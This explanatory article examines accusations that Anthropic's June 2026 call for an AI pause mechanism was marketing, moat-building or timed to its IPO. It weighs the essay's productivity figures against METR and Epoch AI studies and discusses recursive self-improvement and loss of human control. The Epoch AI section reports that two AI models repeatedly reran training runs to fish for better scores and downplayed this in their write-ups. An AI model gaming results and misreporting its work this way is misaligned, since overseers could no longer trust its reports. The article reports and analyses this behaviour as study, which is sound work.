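# Accusations that Anthropic's June 2026 call for an AI pause mechanism was marketing or moat-building

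## What Anthropic proposed in June 2026 and what it was accused of

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of models. On 4 June 2026, it argued in an essay that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, and said it expected to join such a pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Three days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Economists, AI researchers, investors and a former White House adviser attacked the essay. Some called it advertising or lobbying, some saw it as a market leader's attempt to freeze the market, and others thought it was really aimed at future shareholders. Critics also complained that Anthropic was still building as fast as it could.

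### The company, its institute and the essay

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021. The company has since presented itself as more safety-minded than other leading developers, as Huamani noted in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Its main competitors are OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Together these firms make up most of what people in the field call the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Anthropic's Claude had fewer app downloads than ChatGPT in June but a large following among programmers and business customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* (2026) counted that following among the main reasons Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in value. Anthropic's shares, which now trade publicly, rose in late November when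 the company delayed its next model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

The Anthropic Institute, which issued the essay, is a part of Anthropic that Quartz (2026) described as the company's research arm. In a research agenda released on 7 May, the institute said the company saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research. That same week, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

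Clark wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (the "June post" from here on) with Marina Favaro, who leads the Institute. Most of the post is about how much of the company's own work Claude already does, including writing more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into its products and systems. Favaro and Clark extrapolated from this to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They wrote that this had not happened and was "not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

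Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which it thought unlikely. In the second, which it believed the evidence pointed to, AI does most of the work of building AI while people still choose the direction. In the third, AI systems build their successors on their own. The pace of progress then depends on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models, and on how quickly the systems find ways to use it better. Today's models behave in ways their makers did not intend, though rarely. Anthropic feared that in the third future these faults could compound from one generation to the next while people understand the models less and less, until nobody is in control. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, would have to keep up, and a pause is meant to give it time to do so.

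### The proposal, step by step

Anthropic's discussion of a pause takes up five paragraphs at the end of a long essay, under the heading "What should we do?" Anthropic began by saying that slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, because people would have longer to deal with the consequences. But it immediately added that a slowdown that merely let the "least cautious actors" catch up could leave everyone less safe.

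Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, so that alignment research and social institutions could keep pace. They did not ask anyone in this passage to stop on any date or for any length of time. The Institute committed to research and to "actions to help build the systems" that a credible pause would need, but it did not spell out the actions. Such systems would need to let each developer check that the others around the world had really stopped or slowed (called "verification" in this debate), and to prevent a cheat from secretly jumping ahead while everyone else paused.

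Anthropic then turned to its own conduct. If such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The first condition depends on systems that did not exist in June, and the second on what competitors do. Even if both were met, "we expect that we would" is a forecast rather than a promise in the ordinary sense. The sentence also doesn't specify which companies count as near the frontier, whether all of them must stop, or whether a modest slowdown by Anthropic would be enough.

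Readers on the day disagreed about how much this amounted to. The novelist Robin Sloan quoted the whole passage and called it extremely welcome news; his *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) described it as the crispest statement of its kind that Anthropic had made. Gizmodo found the same sentence halfhearted and suspected that the company was thinking of its future shareholders. The wording leaves plenty of room for a company that wanted to back out later, but a sincere company might have written something similar, since it is hard to promise to obey a scheme whose rules nobody has drafted.

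According to Anthropic, a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each must be able to verify that the others have stopped. Someone also has to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and "who adjudicates". Favaro and Clark acknowledged that even detecting a violation, which is a lower bar than verifying a halt, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The inputs are general-purpose, so finding a building full of chips tells an inspector little about how they are being used. The incentive to cheat is also enormous, because whoever carries on while the others wait could take the lead.

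The essay cited as a precedent the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. It acknowledged that such regimes took decades to build and said "We don't have that long," but it did not explain how to build a pause mechanism faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that none of the necessary parts existed: labs had no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, there were no agreed thresholds, and no body had the standing to call a halt.

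Anthropic said that one lab could pause at once, but that this would accomplish "much less" than a coordinated pause. A lone pause would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that Favaro and Clark thought was missing. The company had reasoned the same way in February, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy (its own safety rulebook) a commitment not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", a remark that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, set beside the new proposal. The June version is milder, since it implies that a lone pause would accomplish something. It also compares a lone pause with a coordinated one that nobody could yet carry out. A critic would instead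 compare it with Anthropic's plan to continue its work in the meantime.

The passage ends with promises Anthropic can keep without relying on anyone else. It would organise conversations in the coming months among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and "publish what comes out of it". Outsiders can check these parts of the proposal, along with the research on verification, without waiting for a treaty. Clark explained the purpose to Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, saying the best approach had always been to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. He wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they began hearing about it in earnest.

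### A call for a pause, or for the means to pause

Many readers learned of the proposal through headlines, and several of those described something stronger than what Anthropic had proposed, such as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The headline on Nolan's article in the business magazine Fortune said that the company "urges a global pause on development", although her text gave the condition about multiple labs in multiple countries. Gizmodo called the proposal a "unilateral slowdown", which Favaro and Clark argued against. In China, Fudan University's comment *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said that the company was calling on the major labs to slow down or pause.

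Other headlines more exactly described the proposal as a way to pause AI development rather than a pause itself. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) uses the word "plan", and The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) uses "button".

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was not calling for a pause, according to Business Insider's *Smart People Weigh in on Anthropic’s AI Pause Proposal*. It wanted its leading competitors to have systems in place that would allow one, and it wanted to study the matter before such limits became necessary. This matches the text of the proposal. Headlines that called it a push for a pause were still partly understandable, because Anthropic had also said that a slowdown would likely be a good thing and that it expected to join one.

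In the best-known earlier appeal, a 2023 open letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all frontier labs to actually stop developing powerful new models for six months. Musk signed it and launched an AI company a few months later. Gizmodo recalled the episode in its coverage of the June post, and it helps explain the skepticism about a second appeal from inside the industry.

Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, not a pause, so critics who say it tried to stop its competitors are wrong about what it demanded. But the spokesperson's clarification does not answer Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at New York University, who told people to read the proposal carefully and then complained that Anthropic does not "actually want a pause – at least for now". Marcus agrees with the spokesperson about what Anthropic proposed, and objects to the proposal for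 that reason.

### The days around the post

Much of the suspicion came from the calendar.

- Last week of May: Anthropic closes a funding round that values it at $965 billion, ahead of OpenAI's $852 billion.
- 1 June: Anthropic files confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.
- 3 June: OpenAI publishes a report arguing that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must set the rules for AI.
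- 4 June: Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, tells a Bloomberg conference that public markets suit a business as hungry for capital as AI training.
- 4 June: the Anthropic Institute publishes the June post.
- 5 June: Hof (2026), in *After filing for its IPO, Anthropic says AI should slow down*, adds the verdict "Fat chance."
- 6 June: Potarazu (2026), in *Anthropic wants to hit the brakes while stepping on the accelerator*, makes the complaint of inconsistency.
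- 7 June: IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the idea that self-improving software leads to an all-powerful machine.
- By 10 June: news follows of a $35 billion financing deal for AI chips.

The valuations and Daniela Amodei's remarks come from *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* (2026) in the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, whose reporter saw Anthropic pursuing two very different strategies at once by seeking to go public while appealing for a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, also argued in a report on 3 June, one day before Anthropic's post, that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* compared the report with the post.

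A confidential filing lets the US securities regulator review a company's documents before investors see them. The main one is the S-1, a registration document that describes the company's business and risks. Daniela Amodei said the filing gave Anthropic the option of going public after the review, and she declined to say more about the offering.

In a speech in London in May, Clark had already called for a coordinated global mechanism to slow AI down, as 华尔街见闻 also reported. This makes it harder to believe that someone invented the proposal in the first days of June to go with the filing. It does not rule out a connection to the listing, because firms prepare a listing for months and the May speech falls well within that period.

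### Five charges

The accusations tend to arrive in a bundle, often in a single post on social media. Pulled apart, there are five.

| Charge | What it asserts | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The warning overstates what Claude can do, and the overstatement benefits Anthropic | Abeba Birhane, in the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'* |
| Protecting a lead | A pause would fix the current ranking of companies, with Anthropic at or near the top | Francesco Bianchi, in Business Insider |
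| Favourable regulation | Frightened governments would write rules that suit Anthropic and hurt smaller or open competitors | Kylan Gibbs and Luis Garicano, in Business Insider |
| Timed for the listing | Anthropic chose the moment with its share sale in mind | Gary Marcus, in Business Insider; observers cited by Nolan |
| Inconsistency | Anthropic talks about brakes while it accelerates | Potarazu; David Sacks, in Business Insider |

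Birhane, who runs an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, called the warning "misleading and overly exaggerated" and said that Claude still depends on layers of human experts who check its work. Critics use the term doom marketing for promoting a product by stressing how dangerous it is, but Birhane's complaint is slightly different. She described the warning to the Irish Examiner as a way to evade responsibility by shifting it from the people who design the system to the system itself. The technology writer Tae Kim used an older term, FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", which means alarming talk spread for commercial advantage. Both criticisms depend on the warning being exaggerated.

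Bianchi's charge could hold even if Birhane is wrong about Claude. An economist at Johns Hopkins University, he allowed that "The risk here might be real" but still found it "very convenient for a market leader to ask to freeze the status quo". People who argue this way often speak of a moat, a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. The warning might also still be hype even if a pause turned out to hurt the market leader.

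The investor Jen Zhu Scott argued that Anthropic would benefit from a pause for nearly the opposite reason. She said that the company was "running out of compute and energy" and needed the break. A pause can help either a leader that wants to stay ahead or a company that is about to fall behind, but a critic has to decide which of these Anthropic was in June before anyone can test the economic argument.

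The accusation about regulation does not depend on a pause taking place. Gibbs, who heads the AI company Inworld and once worked at Google DeepMind, argued that governments turn first to whoever warned them, and that this lets Anthropic shape rules on open-source rivals and on chip exports to China. Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics and former member of the European Parliament, called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the key threat to the profits of frontier companies. He predicted that scared officials would forbid them in favour of "trusted developers". The general term for this is regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" before the June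 post. Anthropic rejects that description, according to Nolan.

In June, Sacks wrote mostly about inconsistency. Without naming the company, he listed a frontier lab's warnings of catastrophe, added "then race ahead anyway", and concluded that such a lab wants the government to save people from the lab itself. This criticism of the company's conduct could be valid even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere, since sincere people often act inconsistently. Anthropic's defence is its conditional pledge, which lets it keep building until the others verifiably stop. Marcus would answer that a pledge with that much leeway is "cost-free". Economists would call it cheap talk, meaning a statement that anyone could make without giving anything up, whether or not they meant it.

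Marcus also called the proposal "perfectly timed for the IPO", but on this point the critics' arguments conflict. Kim listed Anthropic's alarm among the causes of a dip in growth stocks, which would be an odd thing for a company to provoke before selling shares. Gizmodo suspected that the IPO explained the proposal's soft wording, because investors do not usually reward a company for slowing down. Nolan reported observers who wondered whether the post was a way to stir up hype. Critics thus use the IPO to explain both why Anthropic spoke up and why it hedged. Marcus's and Bianchi's arguments are also hard to reconcile. If Anthropic would never take the option, as Marcus believes, then the freeze that Bianchi found so convenient would never come, and any profit would have to come from the talk alone.

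None of the five settles whether recursive self-improvement is near or dangerous. IGP challenged that claim directly, as did Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who told Scientific American for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that code written by AI shows a helpful technology and no "great leap". Giansiracusa also doubted that the call to slow down was genuine, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Whether a company is sincere doesn't determine whether what it says is true. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, urged people to read the June post closely and, according to 华尔街见闻, saw it as a mix of self-examination, marketing, and sincere judgement about where AI is going.

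## The charge that the warning was advertising

Critics who call the June post an advertisement argue that a company that describes its product as dangerous also tells people that the product is powerful. They add that most of the post's evidence came from Anthropic's own records of how well Claude does the company's work. Because customers and investors read posts like this one, the critics conclude that Anthropic wrote it to sell.

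The accusation is older than the post. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), critics had long said that Anthropic hyped its products "as so good that they're bad". In June the analyst Rob Enderle gave the fullest version, in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). He thought Anthropic's reported productivity gains were "likely to be legitimate", but called promoting its progress toward recursive self-improvement "a more calculated move". He said it presented Anthropic to investors as the leader in its field and suggested that technology this advanced needs huge and continuing funding to manage safely. Constellation Research, which advises businesses on technology, called the post fascinating, potentially scary and "also great marketing" in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's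 big idea posts*.

The post did reach buyers. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, told online marketers what the post meant for their work and repeated a remark in The Wall Street Journal that critics see Anthropic's warnings as a marketing play.

Fear is less clearly a selling point. A maker's fear of its own hacking tool may suggest that the tool works well, but a bank shopping for a coding assistant has little reason to want one that its maker worries about losing control of. The bank would be more interested in the rest of the post, where Anthropic wrote that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had risen from 26 to 76 per cent in six months. In April, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic could have published all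 this as ordinary product news, so critics have to explain what the warning adds as advertising.

Enderle explains the warning by saying that danger justifies more funding. Ian Dodson, who runs the Dublin education company AICertified, told the Irish Examiner that the warning was about reputation. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute over autonomous weapons, and Dodson thought that Anthropic, now known as "the moral guys", had decided to live up to the name. On his account, the warning advertises the company's character more than its product's strength. He wasn't entirely critical, since he thought Anthropic's interests had for once aligned with those of consumers.

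Amodei has also faced the opposite complaint, that his warnings turned the public against AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he blamed "a crisis of trust" instead, and said the industry could not win the public back with "a glitzy marketing campaign". Both complaints could be right, because the businesses that buy Claude and the voters who dislike AI are mostly different people. But if the warnings did turn the public against AI, any benefit they had as advertising came with a loss of public support.

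### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

People who make this charge often see the June post as the latest in a series of warnings. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 but held back the full version because it feared misuse. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. BibiGPT's *Anthropic is starting to panic…*, a summary of a video about the June post, compares the post to the GPT-2 announcement. Clark also connects the two, as he was OpenAI's policy director at the time of that announcement.

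More recently, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding flaws in software. Futurism wrote that the company "made a show" of this, and compared it with a story about Amodei holding back a powerful model in 2022, only for OpenAI to win the acclaim with ChatGPT. Before June, Germain had argued in *AI companies use fear as a marketing strategy for their powerful systems* that a company which calls its AI too dangerous to release creates demand for it and looks responsible.

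But GPT-2 soon looked harmless, while Mythos, by Anthropic's count, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks. That number again comes from the company itself, but the US National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos also suggests that the model is capable. *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?* (Tham, 2026), a column in The Straits Times, cites a Financial Times report of 5 June that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. An intelligence agency can judge a hacking tool for itself and would have little use for one that didn't work. The same report makes Anthropic's show of restraint look worse, because a model deemed too dangerous for the public was still available to a government that wanted to attack with it.

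### False, exaggerated, or true and convenient

"It's marketing" can mean that Anthropic's claims are false, that they are exaggerated, or that they are true and Anthropic published them for gain. Each accusation requires different evidence, and the critics do not all make the same one.

Birhane comes closest to calling the claims false. She told the Irish Examiner there was "no substantial evidence" of Claude's growing autonomy, and that Anthropic either lacked the evidence or was "not sharing it". She also said the company presented its systems "as if they are fully autonomous". Anthropic did not do that in the June post, where Favaro and Clark wrote that people still set the goals and that Claude lagged well behind in choosing them.

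Others accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Kim, who called the post FUD, ended with "Hey Anthropic, stop it," according to Business Insider, but gave no argument about the figures. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that all the big AI companies were joining a "hype train", and Giansiracusa thought Anthropic was "flirting with the idea of the singularity", the point at which AI progress escapes human control altogether. Scientific American, which published both remarks, asked Anthropic about the criticism that it had overstated its systems' abilities and got no answer.

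Marcus made the most careful version of this charge in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He called the post "a bait and switch", saying that Anthropic had frightened people with the loss of human control when it had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". He did not dispute the coding results, writing that "the progress is real", and he thought the argument for slowing down deserved consideration.

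Marcus and Anthropic disagreed partly because they used "recursive self-improvement" differently. Marcus used it for AI that helps people write code, and said that the industry had achieved it. Anthropic meant AI that builds its successor alone, which nobody had achieved. They also disagreed about whether the first leads to the second. Marcus holds that machines able to do everything a person can will require new ideas, which faster coding does not supply. Anthropic anticipated this objection in a passage headed "What if we're wrong?" There it argued that big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, automating the routine work would speed up the whole field even if Claude never learned to choose good problems.

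Enderle made only the third accusation. He accepted the gains as real and objected to what Anthropic did with them.

### The figures and their caveats

The charges of falsehood and exaggeration can be tested on five figures from the June post.

| Figure | What Anthropic measured | What Anthropic conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Share of lines merged into its codebase that Claude wrote, as of May 2026 | Its tracking has gaps, which probably make the figure too low |
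| 8× | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| 4× | Median guess by 130 research staff of their output with Mythos against no AI, March 2026 | The true figure is probably somewhat lower |
| 3× to 52× | How much Claude sped up code that trains a small AI model, May 2025 to April 2026 | Does not carry over to real training runs |
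| 64% | How often Claude's next step beat the researcher's, at 129 moments in real projects | Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had taken a detour |

Nobody has shown any of these to be false, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. The first is a little conservative. Anthropic's leaders had said publicly that Claude wrote 90 per cent or more of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments, but Favaro and Clark used the 80 per cent figure, which covers only code that went into production. Neither figure measures Claude's share of the work, because Anthropic's engineers decide what to build and review what Claude writes. The company reported that this review had become a bottleneck. The 80 per cent figure is therefore compatible with the layers of human experts that Birhane described.

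The eightfold figure is easier to criticise. Anthropic put it near the top of the post without qualification and conceded only much further down that it was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The post also changes the baseline, comparing current output with 2021 to 2025 in the opening and with 2024 later, although output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025.

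Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about research. Part of Kwa's reasoning is that an engineer's other work limits how much code they can produce. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week writing code and half on everything else, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Even if writing code took no time, the engineer could only produce twice as much. To produce eight times as much, the engineer must have already been spending at most an eighth of the week on other work, which seems low for most jobs. More likely, each line now has less thought behind it, for instance because engineers try many more ideas that come to nothing. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, but on any of these readings, lines of code grow faster than useful work.

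The staff poll is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly admitted in a footnote. Many respondents may not have thought hard about the question, and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) said an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

On the code-speed test, Anthropic told readers not to rely too heavily on the figure of 52, because an inefficient program leaves more room for improvement. The comparison with people is more useful. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster. "Superhuman" is a fair description of performance on that narrow task, where the goal and the scoring were fixed in advance.

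The last figure needs the most care. Researchers had gone off course at all 129 moments, so Claude only had to improve on a poor choice. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about eight points either way. An earlier model had scored 51 per cent in November 2025, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than it appears. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how often each situation arises, so nobody can say how Claude's judgement compares with researchers' over a normal week. Claude was also the judge, both in these tests and for the coding sessions behind the 76 per cent figure.

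Anthropic published the 20 per cent itself, and a company that only wanted to advertise could have left it out. But it put the 64 in the main text with a chart and the 20 in a footnote, along with the warnings about the poll and the 52. The full post is a fair account, but it seems more exciting when skimmed, and most people who heard about it heard from someone who had skimmed it. On these figures, the charge of falsehood fails, but the charge of exaggeration is partly right about the presentation. Marcus's doubt about where the trend leads remains open.

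### METR's visit to Anthropic

In November METR, an outside group, reported on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

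METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of METR's case relies on an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

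The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than most real work. News reports tended to leave out this limitation. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

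METR did not audit the June post, and its data run several months later, but its estimate helps put the post's figures in perspective. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, its researchers thought they got four times as much done, and its models improved twice as fast. These figures measure different things at different dates, so they do not contradict one another. The more directly a figure measures what the warning was about, the smaller it is, but even a doubling is a large change.

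The 80 per cent figure is more doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that METR had credited AI with the effect of both. In his model, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, and doubling compute as well brings the factor to 2. After accounting for the extra compute, he put AI's share of the acceleration below half.

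A suspicious reader will care most about what METR could not publish. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

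This partly answers Birhane, who had said that Anthropic either had no evidence or was not sharing it. On acceleration, Anthropic had evidence and was not sharing it. The public cannot see the documents and now has to trust METR's reading of them, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Congress should demand the full report.

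METR also found a case in which Anthropic had said too little. In a public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

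The factor mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

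A company that always talked up its AI would not have written the August sentence that way. But Anthropic's interest had changed since June, because a higher number in August would have crossed a threshold in its own rules. Even if Anthropic chose the convenient emphasis both times, as a cynic could say, the acceleration would still be real and roughly as large as its private figures indicated.

### Epoch AI's test of AI researchers

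METR studied people working with AI. The research group Epoch AI asked whether AI could do the research alone, which is closer to the self-improvement Anthropic warned about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the results in October.

Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique as good as one humans had recently developed, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after Epoch AI adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements that came from rerunning the same experiment. Sol seemed to have copied the method from earlier work. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

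Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. This should make readers a little more careful with the numbers in the June post that Claude had graded, although a model judging other people's sessions has less to gain than one reporting on its own work.

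Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still failed to match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research and that progress had been exceptionally fast. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

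Anthropic has results that point the other way. Its June post described an AI safety experiment in which Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Claude agents developed training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

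The experiments seem to conflict because they compare AI with different amounts of human effort. The agents beat what people could do in a day or a week but fell far short of a finished piece of published research, even though Epoch AI also gave them a clear score to improve. This is much what one would expect in the second of Anthropic's three futures, where people still supply the direction. The results don't support the idea that Claude was about to build its successor alone, which Anthropic had not claimed.

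### What a motive can show

Anthropic had something to gain from the June post, and several people noticed that others did too. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest large funding rounds for AI startups had gone to those working on self-improvement. Such interests affect how far anyone should take the claims on trust.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. A neutral expert would announce this nine times in ten if it were true and one time in ten if it were false, so the expert's announcement should raise the reader's estimate to about 79 per cent. A company that profits from the news might announce it nine times in ten if true and eight times in ten if false, so its announcement should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. The profit motive removes most of the announcement's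 value as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 30 per cent, because the company is still no more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

By the same reasoning, some parts of the June post deserve more weight than others. Anthropic gained nothing by publishing the 20 per cent result, so that figure is more credible than the 64. Evidence that others have checked, such as METR's finding, hardly depends on Anthropic's motives. A motive would help to establish the third accusation, that Anthropic published true claims for gain, though people often have more than one reason for what they do.

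Twelve days after the post appeared, Tham tried to separate whether Anthropic could be trusted from whether its warning was right. Under the heading "Unreliable messenger, sobering message", she listed reasons to distrust the company, including its work for the National Security Agency and the critics' view that the warning was a hidden marketing campaign. She then argued that its concerns were still valid and that the document pointed to "an undeniable and terrifying reality".

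She was right that hypocrisy does not refute a warning. But her evidence that the danger was real came from Anthropic's own internal data, so her argument relied on a source she had just called unreliable. She also described eight times as much code as "an eightfold increase in engineering productivity", which was a stronger claim than Anthropic had made. In June there was little other evidence. Since November, readers who distrust Anthropic have been able to rely on METR instead, which puts the acceleration at about two times rather than eight.

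## The charge that a pause would protect Anthropic's lead

A pause could protect Anthropic's position even if its warning were entirely true. If all the frontier labs stopped training new models on the same day, they could still sell their existing ones. The company with the best model would keep that advantage until the pause ended, and its customers would have little reason to leave. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, a post on his blog, Reece thought it "pretty convenient if your competition pauses development" while billions of dollars are coming in, because that revenue would continue. Futurism wrote that a pause in June would "cement Anthropic's dominance". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that a freeze would help Anthropic keep its lead in AI systems for businesses and might even increase its market share. Bianchi's remark about freezing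 the status quo makes the same argument.

Anthropic said it expected to stop only if its rivals verifiably stopped too. A leader would lose the least by stopping under that condition. It is also the only condition under which stopping would do much to slow the technology, so a self-interested company and a cautious one would both have set it.

The charge holds only if Anthropic was ahead and keeping its lead was worth more to it than the growth it would give up. Its rivals would also have to agree to pause, since Anthropic cannot make them stop.

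### Ahead on models, short of chips

The critics disagree about where Anthropic stood. In comments to SiliconANGLE, Mueller wondered whether the company wanted time to catch up or only to keep its lead. Scott's complaint that Anthropic was running out of compute and energy suggests it was in difficulty.

A pause on training does not help a lab whose models are behind, because that lab cannot train a better one either. It could help a lab that is behind on something the pause does not restrict, such as chips or data centres. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it was short of chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that spending $5 billion on short-term compute turned a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a loss in the third. A company that rents that much capacity at short notice probably has more work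 than its existing machines can handle.

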